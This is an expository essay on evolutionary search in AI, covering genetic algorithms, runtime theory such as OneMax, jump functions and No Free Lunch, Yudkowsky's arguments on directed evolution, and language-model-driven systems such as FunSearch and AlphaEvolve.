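# Genetic algorithms and directed evolution as tools for building AI

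## What evolutionary search is and why it appeals to builders of AI

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding good designs by trial and selection. A program starts with a set of possible designs, scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats this until the scores stop rising or it reaches a set limit. The design can be almost anything a computer can store and test, such as the shape of an antenna, a timetable, a piece of software, or the wiring of a neural network. The idea comes from biology, where inherited variation and natural selection produced eyes and brains without a designer. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up early because they wanted to build things that nobody knew how to design.

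In *directed evolution*, unlike natural selection, people choose what varies and what counts as success. Breeding plants and animals is a limited form of it. Eiben and Smith (2015), in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, estimate that humans have done this for about twice as long as they have used wheels. Breeders can only choose which organisms reproduce, but an experimenter using a computer also designs the hereditary material and the way it mutates.

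### The loop

Before the search can start, a designer has to choose a *representation* and a *fitness function*. The representation is the encoding in which the computer stores each *candidate* design, such as a string of bits, a list of numbers or the text of a program, and it determines which designs the search can produce. The fitness function is the rule that scores each candidate, and it needs an *evaluator*, the code, simulation or physical test that works out the score. Eiben and Smith note that only the representation and fitness function depend on the problem, so an engineer can move the rest of the algorithm from crane control to drug design with little rewriting.

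For candidates encoded as bit strings, Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, gives a simple version of the loop:

1. Generate a population of *n* random candidates.
2. Score every candidate. One scoring of one candidate is an *evaluation*, the basic unit of cost.
3. Pick two parents at random, with the odds tilted towards higher scores. The same candidate can be a parent more than once.
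4. With a set probability (0.7 is typical), cut both parents at the same random point and swap the tails. This is *crossover*. If no crossover happens, copy the parents as they are.
5. Flip each bit of the two offspring with a small probability, typically 0.001. The procedure that makes such changes is the *mutation operator*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are *n* offspring, replace the old population with them, and go back to step 2.

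One pass through the loop is a generation, and a run typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more.

### Two generations by hand

Mitchell works through one generation with four strings of eight bits. The fitness function counts the ones in a string, so the best possible score is 8. The table extends her example to a second generation, using the same rules and one plausible set of random draws.

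| Start | Score | After generation 1 | Score | After generation 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | E: 10110000 | 3 | I: 10111110 | 6 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | F: 01101110 | 5 | J: 01100000 | 2 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | G: 00100000 | 1 | K: 01101110 | 5 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | H: 01101110 | 5 | L: 01101110 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | | 3.5 | | 4.5 |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string's slice is proportional to its score. The expected number of times a string becomes a parent is its score divided by the population's average, which gives 6/3 = 2 for B, 1 for D, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for C. In Mitchell's example, the wheel lands on B and D, then B and C, and A drops out by chance.

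B and D cross over after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C do not cross over, so their offspring are plain copies. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of the first offspring, giving E, and the first bit of the copy of B, giving H. Both flips happen to turn a one into a zero. The average still rises from 3.0 to 3.5, even though the best string of the starting population is gone.

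In the second generation, the wheel lands on E and F, then on F and H. String G, which has only one 1 and the smallest slice, leaves no offspring. E and F cross over after the fourth bit, so 1011 joins 1110 to make I, which scores 6, and 0110 joins 0000 to make J, which scores 2. F and H are identical, so their offspring are the same string whether or not they cross over. No bits mutate in this generation, which is usual. At a rate of 0.001 per bit, a mutation occurs in a population of 32 bits about once in thirty generations. Mitchell included two in one generation only for illustration.

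Crossover can gather ones into one string or spread them out, but it never changes their total number. E and F have eight between them, and so do I and J. The whole gain in average score comes from selection, which raised the total from 12 to 16 in the first generation, before mutation destroyed two, and from 14 to 18 in the second.

Mutation also supplies values that the population lacks. Every string in the table ends in 0, so selection and crossover alone can never produce 11111111. Only a mutation in the last position can put a 1 there, and with four strings and a mutation rate of 0.001, that takes about 250 generations on average. At four evaluations per generation, this comes to roughly a thousand evaluations, while trying every possible string would take only 256. Evolutionary search starts to make sense when there are too many possibilities to try them all, as with strings of 100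 bits, which are ordinary in practice and have about 10^30 possible values.

### Where the methods came from

The comparison between building a mind and evolving one is as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked how anyone might program a machine to pass for a human in conversation. He thought a program of about a billion binary digits would be enough. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it, provided they threw nothing away. He concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

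Turing proposed writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and teaching it. Nobody could expect to get it right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an intelligent experimenter can measure advantages more quickly than survival of the fittest does. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also probably think of a change that would fix it, instead of relying on random mutations.

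Several largely independent groups then developed working methods in the 1960s. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg developed *evolution strategies* to tune the numerical parameters of devices such as airfoils. By Mitchell's account, his first version had a population of two, one parent and one mutated offspring. Modern versions add many random perturbations to a vector of numbers, then move the vector towards the average of the results, weighted by their scores. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel and his colleagues evolved finite-state machines, which step between a fixed set of states, and named the approach *evolutionary programming*.

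John Holland, at the University of Michigan, invented the *genetic algorithm*, which works on encoded candidates and normally combines mutation with crossover. He was less interested in engineering than the others and wanted a formal account of how adaptation works in nature. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* presented both the algorithm and a theory of it. *Genetic programming*, in which the candidates are themselves computer programs, became a field of its own with John Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992). *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which describes a system in which language-model agents run the search for better programs, still lists Koza's book as its first reference. *Neuroevolution* applies any of these techniques to a neural network's connection strengths, its structure, or both.

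These methods are not sharply distinct. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, separates the older ones mainly by what they search over and how they vary it. Evolution strategies take Gaussian random steps through a space of numbers, while genetic algorithms recombine strings. Twenty years earlier, Mitchell found that there was no generally accepted rigorous definition of a genetic algorithm, and that researchers used the term for methods far from Holland's original.

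### Paying in computation

Evolutionary search appeals to builders of AI because it lets them use computation in place of knowledge about how a part should work. A designer who can recognise success but cannot write the part that would achieve it can run the search instead, given an encoding, a way of scoring candidates, and enough computer time.

An evolutionary program designed the antenna that NASA flew on its ST5 spacecraft. Designing such an antenna by hand is slow and relies heavily on expert knowledge. With the program, the engineers still needed to know how a good antenna performs, but not what shape it should have. Eiben and Smith report that the program generated and tested thousands of designs, many with odd shapes that a specialist would have been unlikely to draw, and that it could adjust them quickly when the requirements changed. The antenna became the first computer-evolved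 hardware in space.

Intelligence also seemed an obvious candidate for evolutionary search. Early AI researchers expected to write the rules of intelligent behaviour directly. Mitchell reports that by the mid-1990s many had come to think those rules were too complex to encode by hand, and hoped that intelligence would emerge from very simple rules applied on a massive scale. Neural networks and evolutionary search were two ways to attempt this.

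The price is easy to write down. If a run lasts *G* generations with *N* candidates in each, and one evaluation costs *c*, the total is about

*G* × *N* × *c*.

Mitchell gives 50 to 1,000 as a typical population size. Over 50 to 500 generations, that comes to between 2,500 and 500,000 evaluations. Running 500,000 evaluations takes about eight minutes of computing if each takes a millisecond, but 57 years if each takes an hour. Using many machines in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing. Eiben and Smith call evolutionary algorithms "approximizers" because even a good result may fall short of the best one, and the search provides no way to tell whether it does.

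### Design-and-test with zero intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought this was a poor trade. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he described natural evolution as the limiting case of design-and-test, with zero intelligence behind each step. Mutations are tiny and random, and selection does not favor a change that would help only later. Evolution also tests only whole organisms, so it cannot try ten livers in one body and keep the best. In his account, evolution succeeds anyway because it has had so many tries, and it can achieve more in a billion blind steps than an intelligent designer can in a few dozen.

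Yudkowsky treated the choice as a question of how to divide a fixed amount of computation. Suppose a machine has 1,000 units to use on improving some part, and testing any one change takes 10. If it makes *n* attempts, it has 1,000/*n* − 10 units for thinking about each one. One attempt gets 990, ten attempts get 90 each, fifty get 10 each, and a hundred get none, which is blind mutation. The best split depends on how much additional thought improves an attempt. Yudkowsky expected blind mutation to be the best option very rarely, because of the computation needed for testing. If testing a change means running an entire AI through a set of problems, thinking hard about the change first adds little to the total. Skipping the thinking is worthwhile only when the test takes very little computation, as with a single sorting routine.

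By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky (2002) allowed in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that directed evolution could help with modular subtasks that have clearly defined measures of performance, and help more than an optimising compiler does, though he insisted that its individual steps were still unintelligent. A small module of this kind takes little compute to test, because nobody has to run the whole system to find out whether a change helped. In the 2001 text he had called directed evolution a tool for "infant AIs", and found it hard to imagine a mature AI using it on anything bigger than a quicksort, a standard sorting routine a few lines long.

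Twenty-five years later, that forecast looks half right. Blind mutation has given way to informed changes wherever a capable model can propose them. But the loop around the mutations has held up better than he expected, and it now works on programs much larger than a quicksort. Whether today's models are "mature" in his sense is debatable.

### Where things stand in 2026

Developers train frontier models by *gradient descent* rather than evolution. Gradient descent calculates which way to change each of the network's parameters to reduce the error, then makes those changes. An evaluation in evolutionary search yields only a single score for the whole candidate, which is far less information than a direction for each of billions of parameters. But gradient descent needs something that varies smoothly, and the text of a program does not, since changing one character can stop it from running.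 A score is therefore often the only guidance available when searching for better code.

Evolutionary search is now used on the code, algorithms and agents around AI models. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as a system with a task and an executable evaluator, a stock of candidate programs, one or more language models that write changes to them, and a procedure for choosing which programs to build on next. Researchers have applied such systems to mathematical constructions, compiler heuristics, hyperparameter tuning, agentic reasoning and low-level GPU routines. Google also offers a commercial version, AlphaEvolve. According to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026), the user provides a baseline algorithm and a goal, and AlphaEvolve searches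 for a better algorithm.

Even when a language model makes every change, much of the computation still goes into failed attempts. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The line of descent from the starting program to the best final one was typically six steps long on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming problems, and most of the other attempts were dead ends. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the agents added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score.

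How far evolutionary search can go in building AI depends on three questions. The first is whether enough computation is available. The search is worth the computation for an antenna or a sorting routine, but evolving a whole intelligence might take more than anyone can supply. The second is whether people can understand the result. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, and a designer who uses evolution because they don't know how to build the system themselves has no blueprint to consult afterwards. The third is whether the result is safe. Yudkowsky's main objection in 2001 was that blind evolution wears away whatever the score does not measure. If he was right, a builder has to ask whether a safety constraint, a property the finished system must have whatever its score, can survive the search.

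## How selection replaces design knowledge, and where it cannot

Evolutionary search was a poor choice for Mitchell's eight-bit strings, but on 100-bit strings it easily beats guessing, as long as the fitness function gives credit for partly correct answers. Theorists have calculated how many fitness evaluations very simple evolutionary algorithms need on average to solve very simple problems. Their results show how large the advantage over guessing is, and which problems selection cannot solve in a practical number of evaluations.

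### One bit at a time

The algorithm they study most, the (1+1) EA, has one parent and one offspring. It starts from a random string of *n* bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and scores the result. The copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Each step takes one evaluation. The standard test problem is OneMax, which Mitchell also used, where the score is the number of correct bits.

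*Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2021) describes the usual way to bound the number of steps a search takes. The method divides the search into levels of fitness, finds the chance of leaving each level in one step, and adds up the average waiting times. If the chance of leaving a level is *p* per step, the average wait is 1/*p* steps.

1. Suppose *i* bits are still wrong. One way to improve is to flip exactly one of them and leave the other *n* − 1 bits alone.
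2. For one particular wrong bit, this has probability (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1). The second factor is never below 1/*e*, or about 0.37, so the probability is at least 1/(*en*).
3. Any of the *i* wrong bits will do. The chance of improving is therefore at least *i*/(*en*), and the average wait is at most *en*/*i*.
4. At worst, every bit starts wrong and the search fixes them one by one. The total is then at most *en*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).
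5. The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of *n*, so the cost is about *e* · *n* · ln *n*.

For *n* = 100 this comes to about 1,250 evaluations. The true average is a little lower, partly because a random string starts with about half its bits right. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070. Blind guessing would take 2^100 attempts on average, or about 10^30.

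The logarithm arises because progress slows as fewer bits remain wrong. With *X* of the *n* bits wrong, the expected progress per step is at least *X*/(*en*), the estimate that *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses in a shorter proof of the same result. On 100 bits, the average number of errors therefore halves in at most about 190 evaluations, regardless of how many errors there are. Fixing the last wrong bit takes about 270 evaluations, because nearly every mutation leaves it unchanged or breaks another bit.

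The result does not depend much on the details of OneMax. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (2011) extends it to scores in which some bits count for far more than others, as long as their contributions add up. Long runs are also rare. On 100 bits, the chance of needing more than about 2,900 evaluations is below one per cent. A larger population does not reduce the number of evaluations. For long strings, *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) puts that number at roughly *e* · *n* · ln *n* or more for every algorithm that relies on mutation alone at this rate.

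A search takes more evaluations when the score is less informative. In a problem called LeadingOnes, the score counts only the correct bits before the first error. Doerr and Kötzing's formula gives about 8,600 evaluations for 100 bits, roughly eight times as many as for OneMax. That is still a small number, because there is always one bit whose correction raises the score.

### When several bits must change together

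If only the complete answer scores, a string with 99 correct bits gets the same score as a string with none, so the algorithm has no information about which is closer. It accepts every change that misses the answer and wanders at random. The number of evaluations needed rises from 1,070 back to something like 10^30, even though the answer is still 100 bits long.

Most interesting problems lie in between. The search makes progress for a while, then reaches a design it can improve only by changing several things at once, because each change alone makes the design worse. Biologists and computer scientists call this a fitness valley. Theorists model it with *jump functions*, in which the score rises with the number of correct bits until only *k* bits are wrong. Every string closer to the solution than that scores lower, except the perfect one.

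At the edge of the valley, the algorithm has to flip those *k* bits and no others in a single mutation. The probability is (1/*n*)^*k* (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−*k*), which is close to 1/(*en^k*), so the average wait is about *e* · *n^k* evaluations. For 100 bits:

| Bits that must change together | Evaluations | Time at one millisecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 27,000 | 27 seconds |
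| 3 | 2.7 million | 45 minutes |
| 4 | 270 million | 3 days |
| 5 | 27 billion | 10 months |

Doerr and Kötzing show that the chance of a run reaching the perfect string without first getting stuck at the edge of the valley is of order 2^−*n*, regardless of the valley's width.

Better algorithms help to some extent. Larger populations without crossover still need at least on the order of *n^k* evaluations. Flipping more bits per mutation can reduce the number of evaluations. For *k* = 5, a mutation rate of 5/*n* reduces it from 27 billion to about 420 million, but the designer would have to know *k* to choose that rate. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) avoids this requirement by drawing the rate at random from a distribution that occasionally produces very large mutations. The number of evaluations still grows as *n^k* for any fixed *k*.

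Crossover can do much better on jump functions. Two strings at the edge of the valley may each have *k* wrong bits, with none in common. They then disagree in 2*k* places, and in each of them one parent has the right value. If crossover picks each bit from either parent at random, it gets them all right with probability 1/4^*k*, or about one in a thousand for *k* = 5. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) cites a runtime as low as order *n* log *n* + 4^*k* for algorithms with special measures to keep the population diverse. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that the best proven speedup for a classic algorithm with natural settings is a single factor of *n*.

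Crossover helps on jump functions only because the wrong bits can be anywhere, so different candidates can have different ones. But a design often needs five particular changes, and making only some of them does harm. Selection then removes every candidate that has only some of the changes, which leaves crossover with nothing to combine.

Yudkowsky described the same limit in biological terms in 2002. He thought evolution would find a thousand separate improvements far more easily than two changes that help only when combined and do harm separately. The formulas support his view, giving about 19,000 evaluations to get a thousand independent bits right and 2.7 million for one particular pair among a thousand bits to change at the same time.

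Yudkowsky's example was the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" of DNA specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning one of the redundant words to a new amino acid would allow new proteins, but it would also corrupt every existing gene that uses the word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A human engineer could plan all these changes and make them at once. He called coordinated changes routine for humans and impossible for evolution. "Impossible" is too strong for a change of two bits, which takes 27,000 evaluations, but it soon becomes accurate as bits are added, because each one multiplies the number of evaluations by the length of the string.

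He allowed one exception when the changes can be made one at a time, and another when a single genetic change has several effects on the organism. An engineer running directed evolution can arrange for either.

### No free lunch

Whether a problem has slopes or valleys depends on how the fitness function scores candidates. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that no algorithm copes well with every fitness function, in the following sense.

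Let *X* be a finite set of candidates and *Y* a finite set of possible scores. A problem *f* gives each candidate in *X* a score from *Y*, so there are |*Y*|^|*X*| possible problems. A search algorithm chooses the next candidate using only the candidates and scores it has already seen, and it never tries the same candidate twice. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of evaluations *m*, and any sequence *d* of *m* scores,

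Σ_*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ_*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where the sum runs over all possible problems. If every problem counts equally, both algorithms have the same chance of obtaining any given sequence of scores. Any measure of performance based on those scores therefore has the same average for both.

For example, two bits give four candidates, and if each candidate scores either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. Once an algorithm has scored two candidates, four of those problems fit the results. Whichever candidate it tries next, that candidate scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two. Earlier scores don't help predict later ones, because for every problem in which good candidates lie close together, there is another in which they don't.

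An algorithm that always moves to the worst neighbour therefore does as well, on average over all problems, as one that always moves to the best. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must lose to it on the rest. Wolpert and Macready warned that tests on a few sample problems are thus weak evidence of how an algorithm will do on others.

The theorem does not imply that all algorithms do equally well on the problems people have. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) wrote that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool and should not be read as a description of the world. Most of the problems in the sum look like random noise, with a string's score unrelated to the scores of strings one bit away.

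Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that the no-free-lunch result carries over to a smaller set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates, in any way, always gives a problem that is also in the set. OneMax on its own fails this test, since a shuffle could give a score of 3 to a string with 99 correct bits. Any set of problems in which neighbouring candidates can never differ by the full range of scores also fails. Sets that pass are rare. In the two-bit case, 31 of 65,535 sets pass. When a set does pass, and each problem has a single best candidate, every non-repeating algorithm has to try half of all candidates on average to find it.

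Knowing that the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply is still no reason to pick one algorithm over another. Wolpert says that performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the problems it will meet, and that anyone who claims an advantage has to argue for that alignment. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) does so for machine learning, arguing that real-world problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks suit it. Wolpert had objected that earlier attempts to refute the theorem by appealing to a preference for simple explanations only assume a particular distribution of problems. He is right that this is an assumption, but it has worked well, and builders of AI have good practical reason to keep making it.

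Knowing the class of problems in advance can make it possible to design a much faster algorithm. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) gave a language-model agent a definition of a problem class and random search as the starting algorithm. The agent had to design a faster algorithm and prove a bound on its expected number of evaluations in Lean, a program that checks proofs. On a problem called CycleUncover, the agent's algorithm needs on the order of *n*² evaluations, while the (1+1) EA needs a number exponential in *n*. Twelve of the 15 runs with frontier models produced a checked bound. The system never compared the algorithms by running them, so the improvement came from reasoning about the structure of the problem.

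### How much a generation can add

Selection is also limited by how little information each step provides. Each step of the (1+1) EA either accepts or rejects a candidate, which supplies at most one bit. Finding an unknown string of 100 bits this way must therefore take at least about 100 evaluations, however cleverly the algorithm chooses them. The (1+1) EA makes only random changes, yet it needs only about eleven times that minimum on OneMax.

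Similar reasoning applies to populations. If selection keeps the better half of each generation, each candidate is subject to one yes-or-no choice. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, and that most selection only removes copying errors from existing genes.

The physicist David MacKay had reached a different answer in 1999. In his model, the fitness of a genome with *G* positions is the number of good bits in it. The population gains up to about one good bit per generation with mutation alone, and can gain on the order of √*G* with crossover. The difference comes from how much the offspring vary. Suppose a genome has 10,000 positions, about half of them good, and crossover keeps the positions well mixed. The number of good bits then has a standard deviation of 50 among the offspring.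 The better half of them average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection adds roughly 40 good bits in one generation. Mutation alone is slower because most mutations in a good genome do harm, and each lineage has to collect its own improvements one after another.

MacKay's result requires every position to contribute to fitness separately, as in OneMax, which is a strong assumption for living organisms and most software. When parts depend on one another, crossover breaks up good combinations as well as creating them. Yudkowsky's 2002 text gives the example of five genes that an eye requires. If each occurs independently in 20 per cent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 has all five.

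The higher rate is available only under certain conditions, including a suitable encoding. Watkins likewise concludes in *Precision of adaptation* that evolution has a much higher information capacity with crossover than without it, but that using this capacity requires distributed genetic codes, which spread information over many positions.

### When a score hides the answer

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which functions evolution can acquire with realistic resources, treating evolution as a restricted kind of learning. Each situation *x* has an ideal response *f*(*x*), either +1 or −1, and an organism has its own response *r*(*x*). The organism's performance is the average of *f*(*x*) · *r*(*x*) over the situations it meets, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random guessing. Selection acts only on this average, not on the results in individual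 situations.

Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any target in the class, from any starting point, with a feasible number of variants, tests and generations. A number is feasible if it grows no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*², in the number of inputs *n*.

Rules such as "respond if inputs 1 and 4 are both on" form one class that passes when all situations are equally common. Each mutation adds, deletes or swaps an input. With *n* possible inputs, that gives about *n*² variants to test at each step, which is feasible, and better rules score measurably higher.

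Selection fails on parity functions, where the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs in a hidden group are on. If the group has 50 inputs, an organism whose rule uses only 49 of them is right exactly half the time, no better than one whose rule uses none. Evolving an arbitrary parity function would take an exponentially large population or exponentially many generations.

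Yet a program that can see individual situations and their correct responses can learn parity easily. It can find the group by solving a set of linear equations, with little more than *n* examples. Averaging everything into one score destroys the information this method uses. A cleverer encoding doesn't help, because Valiant's negative result holds for any representation. The builder has to supply a more informative score or an easier task to start from.

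Valiant proposed that biological evolution proceeds by "evolvable target pursuit", a series of stages in which each target is reachable only because of the environment and what earlier stages produced. In directed evolution, somebody has to choose this sequence of targets, which in nature is a matter of luck.

### Where the design knowledge goes

Suppose an engineer wants to evolve a better four-armed drone, starting from one that flies. A string of 100 bits describes the design, and four of those bits each set one arm to short or long. A drone with four long arms would fly better than one with four short arms, but a drone with arms of different lengths crashes and scores zero.

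With this encoding, the search has to flip four particular bits at once. That takes about 270 million evaluations, or more than eight years if each simulated flight lasts a second. If a single bit sets the length of all four arms instead, the string has 97 bits and the search finds the long arms in about 260 evaluations, or a little over four minutes. The engineer knew that a drone's arms have to match, and used that to exclude only lopsided designs, none of which fly. The shared bit is an example of Yudkowsky's second exception, a single genetic change with several effects.

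The same engineer could keep the bad encoding and put the knowledge into the fitness function and the order of tasks. The first stage measures lift on a test stand, where uneven arms do no harm and each long arm raises the score. The search needs about 570 evaluations to lengthen all four arms. The second stage then scores real flight. This works only because the engineer knows that lift matters and that balance can safely be ignored at first. If that judgment is wrong, the first stage will select for something useless or harmful, as flawed fitness functions often do.

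The mutation operator can also contain some of the design knowledge. An operator that always changes the arms together would do as well as the better encoding. A language model used as the operator can propose matching edits without anyone programming the rule. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) calls such operators learned proposals, as opposed to blind perturbations.

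In each version, the engineer doesn't need to know whether short or long arms are better, because selection determines that. She does need to understand the problem well enough to make improvement possible in small steps. That understanding is easy to get for a drone, but it may not be for a part of a mind, since someone who cannot say how the part works may also not know which of its features have to change together.

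When the knowledge is wrong or out of date, it can also keep the search from finding the best design. If the drone later has to carry a camera on one side, the best design may have uneven arms. A search with the first encoding might take years to find that design, but a search with the second never will, because the second encoding cannot represent it.

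## Mutation: from random changes to edits written by language models

The mutation operator determines how a search divides its computation between producing changes and testing them. An operator that makes random changes uses almost no computation to produce them, but nearly all of them fail their tests. If the operator works out each change first, it uses more computation per change and fewer changes fail. In Yudkowsky's budget problem, a machine has 1,000 units of computation and each test takes 10. The answer depends on how often a change succeeds after a given amount of computation has gone into producing it, and he gave no figures for this.

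### Spending the thousand units

The table below uses invented success rates. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Tries | Thought per try | Chance per try | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 65% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.01 | 39% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.001 | 10% |

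With these rates, ten moderately considered changes give the best chance of success, but other rates would change the ranking. If 990 units of thought gave a success rate of 0.8, the single careful change would be best. If thought helped much less, with rates of 0.3, 0.03, 0.008 and 0.006, the overall chances would be 30, 26, 33 and 45 per cent, and blind mutation would be best. To match one try at 50 per cent, each of ten tries needs a success rate of only 6.7 per cent. In that case, raising the thought per try from 90 units to 990 helps only if it makes each try more than seven times as likely to succeed.

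The number of units a test takes matters as much. If each test takes 1 unit, the machine can try a thousand blind changes. At the table's rate of 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, almost as good as with ten considered changes. If each test takes 100 units, the machine can try only ten blind changes, and the chance falls to 1 per cent. With the same total, it could instead try five changes with 100 units of thought each, for a chance of about 41 per cent, or one change with 900 units of thought, for a chance of about 50 per cent.

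The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from the same source. Suppose a change with an average success rate of 10 per cent really has a 20 per cent chance on half of all problems and no chance on the other half. At least one of ten tries then succeeds 45 per cent of the time instead of 65, and the single careful try is again the better choice. Proposals from one language model are likely to fail on the same problems in this way, so designers of the systems below put a lot of work into making the proposals differ.

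Yudkowsky noted in 2001 that human designers and evolutionary programs had never competed on equal terms, because no human has the patience to make and test a billion improvements. He was sure that a billion human attempts would beat any evolutionary search yet invented. He wrote that a fast enough artificial mind could run the first evolutionary tournament in which every mutation was intelligent. Language models have since made a small version of such a tournament possible.

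### FunSearch: many cheap edits

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, established the pattern that later systems follow. A person supplies a Python program with one function to improve, and an evaluator that scores the result. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It keeps the programs found so far in an archive, divided into "islands" that evolve separately.
2. It picks a few of the better programs.
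3. It puts them in a prompt for a language model, with almost no other information.
4. The model writes a new version of the function.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, and the program joins the archive.

Periodically, the system clears out the weakest islands and restarts them with programs from the surviving ones. Keeping the islands separate prevents one early successful program from taking over the whole population.

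FunSearch found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, the study of how large a collection can get while obeying some rule. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists FunSearch's limits: it evolved 10 to 20 lines of code, needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, used millions of samples from small models, and did not benefit from larger ones. On the budget problem, FunSearch sat close to the blind end of the table, since it used little computation per change and made a great many changes.

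### AlphaEvolve: fewer and better edits

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The user marks which parts of a program may change and supplies the evaluator. The starting code can be as crude as functions that return constants, provided that it runs. After that, the loop goes as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve draws one program from its archive as the parent and several others as "inspirations". The archive combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind instead of only the best overall.
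2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the output of their tests and the user's instructions. The user can add equations or whole research papers. The model can also write instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves those in a separate archive.
3. A language model proposes edits. Each edit consists of a passage to find in the parent program and a passage to put in its place.
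4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator. It can start with easy tests and drop a program that fails them before the expensive tests begin.
5. The program goes into the archive with its scores.

The original version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and cheap, wrote many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally wrote better ones. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as a combination of breadth and depth. Using both models also hedges against the budget problem, because nobody has to know in advance which row of the table applies.

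A language model can make several matching changes in one step. AlphaEvolve's sample prompt includes an instruction to keep changes consistent, so that a program that refers to a new setting in one place also defines it in another. For an operator that makes random changes, these two edits form a fitness valley, because a program that uses an undefined setting crashes. A language model can cross such valleys when ordinary programming knowledge is enough to show which edits are needed together. Valleys that its training data doesn't describe may remain just as hard to cross.

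In tests, AlphaEvolve's results kept improving as the underlying language model did, unlike FunSearch's. Scoring programs on several measures often improved the result even when only one measure mattered. Its designers suspect that programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied material to work from.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, using complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. For 56 years, nobody had found a method that takes fewer than 49, works for ordinary or complex numbers and can serve as a building block for larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known count for 13 other matrix sizes, including a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 one, where it reduced the count from 93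 to 90. For 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the record of 23.

AlphaEvolve found these multiplication methods indirectly. It started with a standard program that searches for them by adjusting numbers with gradient descent, and evolved that program's code. The successful version came after 15 mutations. Among other changes, they added random noise to help the program explore, and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole and half values.

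Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems that ask for a construction with some extreme property. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny. For a problem of Paul Erdős on overlapping sets, a bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. For many of the problems, the system evolved search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The final construction often came from several programs run in succession, with early ones making large gains from a poor start and later ones making fine adjustments.

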